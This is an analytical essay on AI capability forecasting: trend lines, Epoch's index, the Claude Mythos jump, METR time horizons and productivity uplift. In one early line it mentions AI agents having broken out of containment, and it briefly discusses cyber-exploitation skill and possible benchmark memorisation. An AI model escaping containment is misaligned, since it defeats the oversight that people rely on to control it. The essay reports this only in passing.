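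Other observers knew about the curve and rejected it. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago he and his colleagues would have said that the time to panic would be when AI agents broke out of containment or solved a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. Both have now happened. He has no patience with people who respond to each such event by saying that nobody ever doubted it, and then name a new feat that would really change their minds. These people can't use the no-news argument, because it applies only to estimates that already allowed for the event, and they based theirs on the event being far-fetched.

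People who were not following the curve should also put more trust in whoever predicted the release, and Bayes' rule shows roughly how much more. Suppose an observer gives a 30% chance that trend-followers have a sound method, and a certain result has a 70% chance if the method is sound and a 10% chance if it isn't. When the result comes in, the observer should raise their trust in the method from 30% to 75%. This calculation requires a prediction made in advance. An explanation that appears a few days after the event, as Amodei's fourfold rate did for most readers, should raise trust much less.

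In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions) to predict future AI results. Mowshowitz reports that the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. The experts had considered this 3.7 times as likely as the superforecasters had, so someone who had trusted the two groups equally on such questions should now favour the experts by 79 to 21. The experts also gave higher probabilities to the scores that models reached on three benchmarks, by factors of 2.2 to 3.5. But multiplying all four factors would overstate how far to favour the experts, because fast overall progress made all four results more likely.

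The AI researcher Daniel Eth thought the superforecasters had relied on the rule that dramatic things rarely happen instead of the steady exponential growth of AI. But an explicit extrapolation is a cleaner test. In March 2025 the writer Benjamin Todd published figures for what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 if existing trends continued. In October 2026 he found that AI had exceeded those figures (*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd 2026). Even so, his forecasts had been better than most. AI experts had also underestimated progress, and superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most.

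Many forecasters would have done better by copying a published trend, though even the trend was too low. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic. Todd found that what they promised in six months tended to take six to eighteen. In one of the slower cases, Amodei predicted in March 2025 that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months, but by September Mowshowitz put the share at about 40%. Newcomers should trust a method with a good record more than a person who was right once.

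### Why a predictable event can still matter

Scott Alexander argues against learning much from dramatic events but thinks they matter a great deal for coordination. His example in Astral Codex Ten is the film producer Harvey Weinstein. People in Hollywood already knew that abuse was common there, and many had heard about Weinstein, so they learned little from the accusations of 2017. But now everyone knew that everyone else knew. Joining a campaign against abuse is risky if it may fail because too few people join. Once people could see that others were ready to act, joining became safer, and the #MeToo movement grew quickly.

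DeepSeek's release had a similar effect. President Trump called it a wake-up call, and for a few weeks investors, officials and journalists were all discussing Chinese AI and knew that the others were too. Amodei had argued for stricter export controls on chips a few weeks earlier. Although he regarded V3 as an expected point on an existing curve, he chose to make the case again while far more people were listening.

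An event can also lead many people to the same wrong conclusion. After GPT-5 came out, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said that the idea of imminent AGI had been harmful and was now "effectively proven wrong". According to Obsolete, David Sacks, who led the administration's AI policy, declared the "Doomer narratives" wrong two days after the launch, and the president soon allowed Nvidia to sell its H20 chips to China. That decision may well have had other causes. But an official who wanted to prepare for rapid progress now had to argue against a view that everyone in Washington seemed to hold, even though GPT-5 had matched the trend line.

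Alexander advises campaigners to use such moments for the goals they already had, because public attention lasts only a few weeks. He also asks them not to mistake that attention for evidence.

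## Deciding which trend line a release is on

The no-news argument depends on the release being on trend. To check this, a forecaster has to choose a measure of ability, whose models to include, the period over which to fit the line, and the shape of the curve. Forecasters who choose differently can disagree about whether the same model is on trend.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected partners, because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Over the next two months, analysts placed it anywhere from three weeks to seven months ahead of trend.

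### A bend in Anthropic's own index

In the model's system card, a report on its abilities and risks, Anthropic introduced its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It uses Epoch's method and much of Epoch's data, about 300 models in all, but adds hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Scores on the two indices therefore aren't comparable.

To test for acceleration, Anthropic used only its models that had set a new high. It took each of the three models before Mythos Preview in turn as a breakpoint, fitted one straight line to the period before it and another to the period after, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 1 would mean no change. The ratios ranged from 1.86 to 4.3.

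The range is wide because each breakpoint spreads the same jump over a different length of time. Suppose an index has been rising by 14 points a year and a new model lands 5 points above the line. If the later period is two months long, its slope is 44 points a year, more than three times the old rate. If it is a year long, the slope is 19 points a year, about 1.4 times the old rate. Results from later models are needed to tell whether the rate itself has changed, and Anthropic acknowledged that it didn't know whether the faster trend would continue.

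Most of the benchmarks were also too easy for Mythos Preview, which made its score imprecise, and Anthropic thought a different reasonable selection of benchmarks could noticeably raise or lower it. As one check, the company recalculated the index at each earlier release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model had looked like a break when it came out. Anyone who thinks they have found a break can run the same check.

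Based on interviews with its researchers, Anthropic concluded that the gains it could identify came from human research, with little help from AI. It kept the details confidential.

### The same model against the whole industry

The writer Ramez Naam converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch's scale to compare Mythos Preview with other companies' models. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's account of the result in *Claude Mythos #3*, Mythos Preview broke the trend of earlier Claude models but not the industry's, because Claude had been well behind OpenAI's models and was now narrowly ahead.

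The table shows how far behind Claude had been. It compares scores that Epoch AI published for several Claude models with the industry trend line Epoch fitted in September 2026.

| Model | Released | Score | Industry line | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 143.0 | 147.1 | 3 months behind |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 144.4 | 150.0 | 5 months behind |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150.0 | 154.3 | 4 months behind |
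| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 | 157.1 | 2 months behind |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | about 161 (converted) | 159.5 | 1 month ahead |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 | Less than a month ahead |

Anthropic's progress had sped up, while the best model in the industry was about as good as the line predicted.

Ryan Greenblatt disputed that the conversion was meaningful, and it does have weaknesses. Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic had fixed its scale to the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which made its scores too high, and that Naam's conversion only partly corrected this. A commenter on Todd's post added that the converted score comes from Anthropic's own data, so it isn't an independent measurement. Mowshowitz accepted the conversion but thought Mythos Preview should be compared with earlier Claude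 models. It presumably had the same weaknesses on Epoch's benchmarks as they did, so if it no longer lagged, he counted that as a break from the trend.

Point Estimate's *How good is Mythos?* made a more independent estimate by running Epoch's public code on the benchmark results that Anthropic had published. This gave a score of 160.35, about a month ahead of trend, with a range from one month behind to 3.7 months ahead. Replacing a flawed coding benchmark with a better one, SWE-bench Pro, and adding a few other benchmarks raised the estimate to 161.5, or two months ahead. That estimate would fall by 0.9 points without SWE-bench Pro, and Anthropic's checks did not rule out that the model had memorised some of that benchmark's answers.

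Epoch's September data include no score for Mythos Preview, but they give Fable 5, the generally available version of Claude Mythos 5, a score of 162.5. In June, Anthropic described Mythos 5 as only modestly better than Mythos Preview on its own index, so the estimates of around 161 for Mythos Preview look about right.

The choice of release date matters too. Point Estimate noted that analysts dated other models from their public release, but Mythos Preview from its announcement. If they had dated it from 9 June, when Fable 5 brought similar abilities to the public, a score of 161 would have been almost a month behind the trend.

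A forecaster who wants to know when the first company will reach a milestone should use the industry's trend line. Someone looking for signs that AI has begun to speed up research inside Anthropic should use Anthropic's own line, though that line can also bend because Anthropic is catching up with rivals.

### Seven months ahead on cybersecurity

Estimates of the model's cyber skills depended even more on which tests were used. In May, Point Estimate pooled the public results and put Mythos Preview only 0.75 months ahead of trend. It put OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out about two weeks after the announcement, 1.4 months ahead. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index. It put Mythos Preview seven months ahead, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead.

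Part of the disagreement was about which model people had tested. Some early results came from a preliminary version that was close to GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners received a much stronger one. In May, no model had yet completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack designed by the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute. The stronger version later completed it in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten.

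Benchmark ceilings also hid the jump. Point Estimate's best evidence against a large jump was CyberGym, on which Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 81.8%. Epoch AI suspects that models can hardly do better on CyberGym, because some task descriptions are vague and the instructions are unclear. Two newer benchmarks with more room for higher scores showed a clear gap between the models.

Epoch's seven-month figure mostly measures one skill, writing code to exploit a known weakness. The best models had nearly mastered every public benchmark for finding weaknesses in source code. Reports of serious vulnerabilities from 21 organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. In curl, which is heavily checked software,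 Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

### Four explanations, and what later models showed

Todd considered four explanations for the jump on Anthropic's index. Each has different implications for later models:

- It could be a fluke, or Anthropic catching up with its rivals. Later models would then stay close to the industry's line.
- Anthropic may have used an unusually large amount of computing power. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests that it was about five times larger. Anthropic couldn't repeat such an increase every time, so its models would stay at a higher level but improve at the old rate.
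- The model may have learned general skills, such as planning and correcting its own errors, that help with tasks of any length. Progress on long tasks would then keep accelerating.
- AI may have made Anthropic's researchers so productive that progress had tripled. The acceleration would then continue and probably grow.

Todd thought the first two were the most plausible. He doubted the fourth because the models that helped build Mythos Preview didn't seem to speed up research enough. He also listed what to watch over the next three months, including the model's 80% time horizon and whether the next one or two big releases were above trend on Epoch's index.

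METR's measurement was too imprecise to determine which trend line Claude Mythos was on. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives the 50% time horizon of an early version as at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. If the horizon had doubled every 129 days from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, it would have reached about 17 hours by the announcement. Todd had inferred a horizon of around 40 hours from Anthropic's index. Both figures are inside the interval.

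Later models were more informative. Claude Opus 4.7 came out nine days after the announcement, and its system card put it one point above the line through Anthropic's models up to Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the same line. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 was above the old line by a similar amount, and concluded that its models were improving at a roughly constant rate. A constant gap means growth has returned to its old rate from a higher level, as Todd's second explanation predicts.

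Epoch fitted its September line partly to the big releases Todd was asking about, so the line isn't a fair test of his question. A straight line fitted to Epoch's September scores for only the 11 record-setting models before Mythos Preview rises by 13.4 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 161, which is two months ahead of that line. GPT-5.5 Pro, which set the next record in late April, was also two months ahead, Fable 5 was a little over one month ahead, and GPT-6 Astra was one and a half months ahead. These leads are within the usual scatter and didn't grow over five months, so the industry's rate of progress had probably not changed much.

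Anthropic's own progress did speed up over a longer period. On Epoch's scores, its best model gained 12.6 points between October 2024 and September 2025, or 13.5 a year, and then 15.6 points by June 2026, or 22.4 a year. In the METR investigation that Cotra discussed, the investigators thought AI automation was probably the main reason for Anthropic's fast progress in the year to October 2026. Todd's fourth explanation may therefore be right about the year as a whole, even if human research and a bigger training run account for Mythos Preview.

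Meanwhile, the jump had become part of the baseline for judging later models. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the next pair of models, places their score on Anthropic's index "right on its Mythos-era trend". A company that redraws its trend line after every jump can find each new model on trend even as its progress speeds up.

### When the line itself has moved

Epoch AI's line has moved much further than Anthropic's. Epoch fitted its older line to models from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. That line rises by about 6 points a year and would reach about 145 by September 2026, when Astra was released. Astra scored 166, which the older line would not reach until the end of 2029.

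So Astra was on trend by the current line but more than three years early by the older one. Someone who based their timeline on progress in 2023 and hasn't updated it since should be very surprised by Astra's score. Someone who switched to the steeper line in 2025 should have changed their timeline then, and had little to learn from the score.

Epoch has published several estimates of how much progress sped up:

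| Data up to | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio | Start of the faster trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 8.3 | 15.5 | 1.85 | April 2024 |
| April 2026 | Not given | Not given | 2 to 3 | First reasoning models |
| September 2026 | 6.4 | 14.2 | 2.2 | First reasoning models (September 2024) |

The estimates differ mainly because the analyses used different methods. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* used models going back to December 2021, which makes the earlier slope steeper because scores rose quickly in 2022. It also fitted one continuous line with a single bend, while the two later analyses fitted separate lines to reasoning models and other models, so that reasoning models could start at a higher level.

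On the September figures, the new line begins 4.7 points above the old one, about nine months of progress at the old rate. A continuous line can't jump, so it spreads that gain over time, which is probably why it bends in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model. Epoch also revises old scores as it collects new results. Gemini 3 Pro's score, for example, went from 154.0 to 153.1.

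All three analyses found that the pace of progress roughly doubled, and the first one's 90% range, 1.3 to 3.1 times, includes the other two estimates. But in April, Epoch AI found that several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted hidden data well, so a sudden change of slope is only one way to describe the data. It found no acceleration on WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks on which models get five attempts and no outside tools, although the data from before reasoning models covered only about a year.

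The agreement between Epoch's index and METR's time horizon may also be weaker evidence than it looks. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* points out that the size of a point on such an index depends on modelling assumptions, much as it does for IQ. Both measures show an acceleration in 2024, but a shared flaw could have produced both results.

### Lines drawn afterwards

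With so many choices, people can easily find a line that fits a model once they know its results. Eliezer Yudkowsky raised this objection in a debate with Paul Christiano, a fellow AI alignment researcher, published in November 2021 as *Yudkowsky and Christiano discuss "Takeoff Speeds"*. Christiano expected AI to advance along fairly smooth trends, with its economic effects building up over several years, while Yudkowsky expected more abrupt change. Yudkowsky complained that after a surprising advance, people can look back and find a measure that had been rising smoothly, but that this doesn't show anyone could have used it to predict the advance.

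Suppose ten independent measures each have a trend line with a 90% band, and all ten trends are holding. The chance that a new model misses at least one band is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. Someone who can choose which measure to cite can therefore usually find an apparent break, and can almost always find a measure that is on trend. Real benchmarks tend to rise together, which lowers the 65%, but there are far more than ten to choose from, which raises it.

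Changing the scale on which progress is measured can turn a steady trend into a jump. Mowshowitz quotes an example from Scott Alexander in which an AI system starts with an IQ of 100 and gains one point a year. Its success rate on tasks that require an IQ of 120 stays at zero for twenty years, then goes straight to 100%. Mowshowitz replies that some important tasks do have such a threshold, so what AI can do may change suddenly even if the underlying ability grows smoothly. He thinks automated AI research may be one of these tasks.

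The natural remedy is to name the measure, the companies, the period, the curve and its error range before the release. Anthropic introduced its slope-ratio test in the same document as Mythos Preview, so the bend did not contradict any published prediction. By June the method was public, which made Mythos 5 a better test. Todd named his measures in advance, but without error ranges. Epoch specified all five for its September trend line before Astra was released.

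Yudkowsky and Christiano found it hard to agree on predictions that would separate their views, but they publicly gave different odds on one. Christiano gave an 8% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. AI reached that level in July 2025, more than three years after they published these forecasts. Someone who had trusted them equally on such questions should now favour Yudkowsky by at least two to one, a modest change based on a single result.

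### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for sudden jumps in the history of many technologies. To compare them, its researchers converted each jump into years of progress at the earlier rate:

size of the jump in years = (new result − result the old trend predicted for that date) ÷ old yearly rate

If the old trend was exponential, the same calculation works with logarithms. AI Impacts was mainly interested in jumps of ten years or more. The first nuclear weapons were thousands of years ahead of the trend for explosives in energy released per kilogram, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in energy released per dollar, although the evidence on costs was weak.

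The same formula gives very different results for Mythos Preview:

| Trend line | Months ahead |
|---|---|
| Cyber benchmarks that Point Estimate pooled in May | 0.75 |
| Epoch's general index, current industry line | 1 to 2 |
| Anthropic's index, earlier Claude models | 5 to 7 |
| Epoch's cyber index in June | 7 |
| Epoch's general index, line from before reasoning models | 35 |

None of these comes close to the ten-year threshold, but that threshold suits technologies that change slowly. If the time horizon doubles every 129 days, a model seven months ahead of the trend can handle tasks about three times as long as expected.

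Stating a result in months also gives its effect on a timeline, because a lasting change in level moves the expected date by the same number of months. The dispute between Anthropic's index and Epoch's therefore makes a difference of about five months to someone who expects the milestone in the 2030s. It matters much more to someone who reads the jump as the start of a faster rate.

### Curves that disagree

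On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR calculated from these data that loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to computing power, would have suggested a slowdown.

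This is a large jump by AI Impacts' measure. Ten months at seven times the old rate equals almost six years of earlier progress, which puts loss about five years ahead of its old trend. But Astra, which OpenAI released during those months, was less than three weeks ahead of the trend on Epoch's index.

The two curves measure different things. Loss describes a model after the first stage of training, and companies do much more work on it before they release it. Some of the models with the lowest loss may not be public yet. A model that predicts OpenAI's code better may also not score much higher on the benchmarks in Epoch's index. METR could only choose its breakpoint after seeing the data, as Anthropic did, and a different breakpoint would change the ratio. But that choice is less likely to explain a change that has lasted most of a year than a slope based on two models released two months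 apart.

People who extend Epoch's line had no reason to change their estimates when Astra came out. But scaling laws failed badly in November, so people who rely on them should expect faster progress, even if released models haven't shown it yet. If the lower loss leads to better models, new releases should start to exceed Epoch's band. Epoch had already set the top of that band at 176 for a model released at the end of December 2026.

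## Whether the curve measures what the forecast is about

A trend line gives the date when AI will reach a certain score. To date a milestone, such as the full automation of AI research, a forecaster also has to decide which score corresponds to it. The fourth premise of the no-news argument, that the date depends only on the trend, requires this decision to be settled. If it isn't, a model with exactly the expected score can still move the estimate, because people can try the model and find out what AI with that score can do.

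For the forecaster who expects the milestone when the best model reaches 200 on Epoch's index, the trend line gives a date of February 2029, and Astra's score alone barely changed it. If the forecaster is impressed after working with Astra for a month and decides that 190 will be enough, the date moves more than eight months earlier, to around the end of May 2028, because the trend rises 14 points a year. If Astra instead keeps failing at jobs the forecaster thought it could do, and they raise the threshold to 210, the date moves later, to October 2029.

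### Predictable scores and unforeseen abilities

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) described an early form of this problem. Scaling laws let companies predict a language model's loss before they trained it, but not which specific tasks it could do. GPT-3's loss, for example, fell smoothly as OpenAI made the model bigger. Yet a version with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) solved fewer than one in ten three-digit additions, while the full version, with 175 billion, solved about 80%. Someone who had predicted the full version's loss exactly would still have learned something from testing its arithmetic.

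The paper argues that predictable improvement encourages companies to build such models quickly, while the models' unpredictable abilities make the consequences of release hard to anticipate.

Epoch's index tracks practical ability more closely than loss does, but equal gains in score still needn't be equal gains in ability, as Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability*. If a coding agent's success rate rises by only four points, from 95% to 99%, it fails a fifth as often, and its user may be able to stop checking every result. On another benchmark, the same gain might make no practical difference.

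### METR's longer tasks and its tests of judgment

The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) describes enthusiasts and worriers citing METR's time-horizon chart as evidence that AGI or catastrophe, respectively, is close. But the chart covers only programming and AI research tasks, and it doesn't measure how many jobs AI could take over.

On 20 November METR updated the chart with tasks that take people far longer than the old ones and some that are more open-ended. Kinniment and colleagues found that public models now have 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, models usually match or beat skilled people who tried the same tasks.

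For a forecaster whose milestone is a 50% horizon of one working month (167 hours), the update changed little. Reaching that from 27 hours takes 2.6 doublings, or about nine and a half months at the new rate, which gives September 2027. METR's earlier fit, starting from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours, gave June 2027, with a range from March to October. The new growth rate is faster, but 27 hours is about half of what the earlier fit would have predicted for November. Because the tasks are different, the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that the models fell behind the earlier trend.

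The new rate is also uncertain. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have timed stronger people on the harder tasks. If so, the longest tasks would take a typical professional longer than METR's times indicate, and horizons are growing faster than the chart suggests. Only METR's unpublished data could settle this. Fithian recommends reading any horizon alongside plots of how task difficulty for AI changes with the time humans need, especially as benchmarks add longer tasks.

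METR's results on judgment bear more directly on the fourth premise. Newsroom America describes two of the tests, drawing on a report in MIT Technology Review. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. But METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while a year ago models were "clearly below the bar". Presumably an evaluation can meet a minimum standard without being useful to METR.

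The difference comes partly from how companies train models. Reinforcement learning works well when a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to use when success is vague or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

If automating AI research requires both checkable work and judgment, it will arrive only when AI is good enough at both. If a forecaster expects that by 2028 for checkable work and by 2032 for judgment, a model that lands on METR's trend line supports the 2028 date but leaves the forecast for automated research at 2032. The better rating for Opus 5.5 could change that forecast, because it is evidence about judgment. But two verbal ratings a year apart aren't enough to estimate a rate of improvement, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks that require judgment to remain hard to establish.

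### Benchmark horizons and work inside the companies

Two days before METR's update, OpenAI reported that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original collection. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used OpenAI's data and similar data from Google to estimate the size of the gap. The comparison has three steps:

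1. Take a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
2. Convert the score into a METR time horizon at 80% success.
3. Divide the result by the 80% horizon in the company's own work.

| Horizon that Naam compares with the companies' data | Multiple of OpenAI's | Multiple of Google's |
|---|---|---|
| Converted from the same model's index score | 33 | 41 |
| Original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
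| Converted from the best index score on 1 September | 133 | 177 |

The last row uses a horizon of 26.7 hours. Dividing that by 133 and 177 gives about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The first row's ratios of 33 and 41 therefore imply that models with benchmark horizons of more than six hours could reach 80% success inside the companies only on tasks of around ten minutes. The first row is the fairest comparison, because the last row compares the best model from any company with the models that OpenAI and Google had data on.

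Naam takes up three objections, one of which is that Epoch's index may be the wrong starting point. We can check this against METR's own figures. METR's 80% horizons have been four to six times shorter than its 50% horizons, so the 50% horizon of 27 hours it found in November would correspond to roughly 4.5 to 7 hours at 80% success. That is far below the 26.7 hours behind the ratios of 133 and 177, so those ratios look several times too high. But it is close to the roughly six hours behind the ratios of 33 and 41.

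Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies. Naam uses little or no Anthropic data because the company hasn't published figures as detailed as OpenAI's. But a factor of 33 is five doublings, or a year and a half of progress at METR's latest rate. In September the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI were within a few points of each other on Epoch's index, where a year and a half of progress is about 21 points. Anthropic's models might do better in real work than their scores suggest, but a lead that large would be surprising.

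If some real tasks are impossible, that could explain much more of the gap. An employee may ask an agent for something that depends on missing data or can't work at all. Suppose 15% of tasks are like this. To finish 80% of all tasks, a model then has to finish 94% of the possible ones (0.80 ÷ 0.85). On METR's curve, if a model's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon, its 94% horizon is a twenty-fifth of its 50% horizon. The impossible tasks alone would make the 80% horizon look five times shorter. If more than 20% of tasks were impossible, no model could reach 80% at any length.

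The two sides may also be measuring human time differently. METR's times are for people new to the code. On a few of METR's own programming issues, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. If the companies' figures are for their own experienced staff, a 12-minute task at OpenAI might count as an hour or more on METR's scale. This difference in units and a modest share of impossible tasks could account for most of a 33-fold gap, though the models would still be less useful to OpenAI than a six-hour horizon suggests.

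### A constant gap and a widening one

When forecasting dates, the size of the gap matters less than whether it is growing. If real work always lags benchmarks by a factor of 33, every milestone in real work arrives about five doublings later. The forecaster can correct for that delay once and then go back to extrapolating the trend.

A widening gap means that ability in real work grows more slowly. If benchmark horizons double every d months and horizons in real work double every r months, the gap between them doubles every g months, where

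1/g = 1/d − 1/r

Suppose benchmark horizons double every 3.6 months and real-world horizons every 7.2. The ratio between them then doubles every 7.2 months. The table shows when the 80% horizon would reach one working month, starting from October 2026.

| Assumption | Starting horizon | Doubling time | One working month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real work matches benchmarks | 6.6 hours | 3.6 months | March 2028 |
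| The gap stays at 33 | 12 minutes | 3.6 months | September 2029 |
| The gap doubles every 7.2 months | 12 minutes | 7.2 months | August 2032 |

A constant gap delays the milestone by a year and a half, and the widening gap delays it by another three years. The widening gap also makes an on-trend benchmark score less informative, because each doubling on the benchmark brings less than a doubling in real work.

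Naam says the gap is widening. Between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than either *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. That would be important evidence if it continued, but four months is barely longer than the benchmark horizon takes to double, and the tasks may have changed. Employees tend to give an agent harder and vaguer work once they have seen it handle easier tasks, so the measured horizon can stay flat while the model improves.

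Older evidence suggests a steadier gap between performance on tidy and messy tasks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objected that no model then tested had succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of METR's tasks, those most like real work. But Kwa and colleagues had found that models were improving about as fast on messy tasks as on tidy ones.

Some forecasters had already allowed for a gap. In 2025 Greenblatt expected about two years to pass between AI doing month-long benchmark tasks and AI automating research engineering. A forecaster who made a similar allowance shouldn't add another year and a half for Naam's factor of 33, since the two delays may be the same one. A forecaster who treated a month-long benchmark horizon as the milestone itself has much more reason to change their estimate.

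### If Mythos had made staff four times as productive

Uplift is a more direct measure for anyone forecasting the automation of AI research. In April, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview mentioned a survey in which staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive. Although the model was close to the industry trend on general benchmarks, Greenblatt wrote in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that he would radically shorten his timelines if the fourfold figure were true.

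He took it to mean that using AI would help Anthropic as much as having every technical employee work four times as fast at everything, including meetings. If he believed this, his median estimate of the time until AI can take over all coding would drop from four years to about 1.3, and his median for AI matching people at AI research and development would drop from five years to about 2.5.

Greenblatt also estimated how much such a gain would speed up AI progress. If staff work L times as fast and have C times as much computing power for experiments, he expects algorithms to improve L^0.55 · C^0.45 times as fast. He attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to algorithms and the rest to larger training runs, so with computing power unchanged,

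speed of AI progress = ⅔ · L^0.55 + ⅓

For L = 4 this gives about 1.75 times the normal speed. But progress at that speed would shorten a four-year wait only to about 2.3 years, so the speedup alone can't explain a drop to 1.3 years. Greenblatt says almost all of the drop would come from learning that AI was further along than he had realised. A model that made researchers four times as productive in 2026 would have to be much closer to replacing them than he had inferred from its benchmark scores.

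He didn't believe the figure. He roughly guessed that AI made Anthropic's staff about 1.55 times as fast, which by his formula speeds up progress by only 18%. He thought that well-informed employees who had considered the question carefully would also put the gain closer to 1.5 than to 4.

One problem was that Anthropic hadn't published the survey question or said how long people spent answering it, and "four times as productive" can mean very different things. Suppose an employee uses AI to do in one week what would otherwise have taken four. If half of that work was charts and small tools they wouldn't have bothered to make without AI, the company has gained much less than three extra weeks of useful work. Hiring four times as many people is also less useful than making the existing staff four times as fast, and having AI write 90% of the code is worth much less than making everyone ten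 times as fast.

People who agree on the size of the uplift could still disagree about how much it speeds up AI progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take an uplift of around 40x, about ten times what it saw. Under Greenblatt's formula, about 5.3x would be enough, and he believed the figure was about 8x in a model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*.

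The survey could have moved timelines in either direction. Greenblatt would have shortened his if a careful measurement had come out near four, and he guessed that some people at Anthropic would lengthen theirs if it came out much lower than they expected. Mythos Preview's position on a trend line could not have settled this. Outsiders got better evidence in November from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the investigation Cotra discussed.

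### Mathematics as a preview of AI research

Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On 13 November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he said he now thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects AI to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030.

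Some of Patel's evidence is about how companies use AI internally. The top tenth of OpenAI's researchers by AI use went from spending about $1,000 a day on coding agents at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 at the end of August. Anthropic reported that Claude led over 26% of its AI research and development work in August, compared with less than 1% in February. Greenblatt's caution applies to both figures, because spending and shares of work are hard to convert into a gain in speed.

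Patel says mathematics was a very important part of the change. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2024 they could barely solve any high-school competition problems. In 2025 they reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In the autumn of 2026, AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Problems, in 88 hours.

These results may well have been on trend by benchmark scores. Astra was close to Epoch's line, and its mathematics score was only 4 points above its overall score, which is equivalent to between three and four months of progress. Some of the proofs came from models that OpenAI hadn't released, so outsiders can't place those models on the line. But even a forecaster who had predicted every score correctly wouldn't have known at what score AI would start solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for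 decades.

That threshold turned out to be lower than many people had assumed. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, wrote that there was very little evidence that AI could ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel accepts that progress has been lopsided but draws the opposite lesson, which is that AI solved a Millennium Problem without being able to do either. People who thought such problems would have to wait for deeper understanding had something to learn from these models, even if the scores were exactly what they expected.

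Patel then argues that solving well-defined problems matters even more in AI research. Mathematicians mostly want to understand things, so a proof of an obscure conjecture is valuable mainly if it leads to new theory, whereas AI companies mostly want to know whether a new training recipe works, whatever the reason. An AI that tries thousands of ideas and combines methods from neighbouring fields could be very valuable to them. Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind modern language models, published in 2017. Many researchers already knew about its central idea, attention, and the AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks they could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

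The results in mathematics support one part of this case much better than the other. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that AI will be superb at well-defined problems by 2030, and a 40% chance that this would be enough to automate AI research. If it can't happen any other way by then, the chance of automation by 2030 is

0.5 × 0.4 = 20%

After a year of famous proofs, the forecaster raises the first number to 90%, and the estimate rises to 36%. More proofs can't raise the estimate above 40% unless the forecaster also learns more about what AI research requires. Patel's points about training recipes and the transformer may be good arguments for raising the 40%, but they were available before the proofs, and the proofs do little to confirm them.

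The comparison calls for caution because a computer can check a formal proof with little computation, while testing a new training recipe may require an expensive experiment. Some recipes that work in small models also fail in large ones. METR's tests suggest that models are still weak at designing evaluations, which AI researchers need in order to know whether an idea has worked. Evidence of gains in research speed, such as METR's assessment of Anthropic, is therefore a better test of the comparison than another theorem would be.

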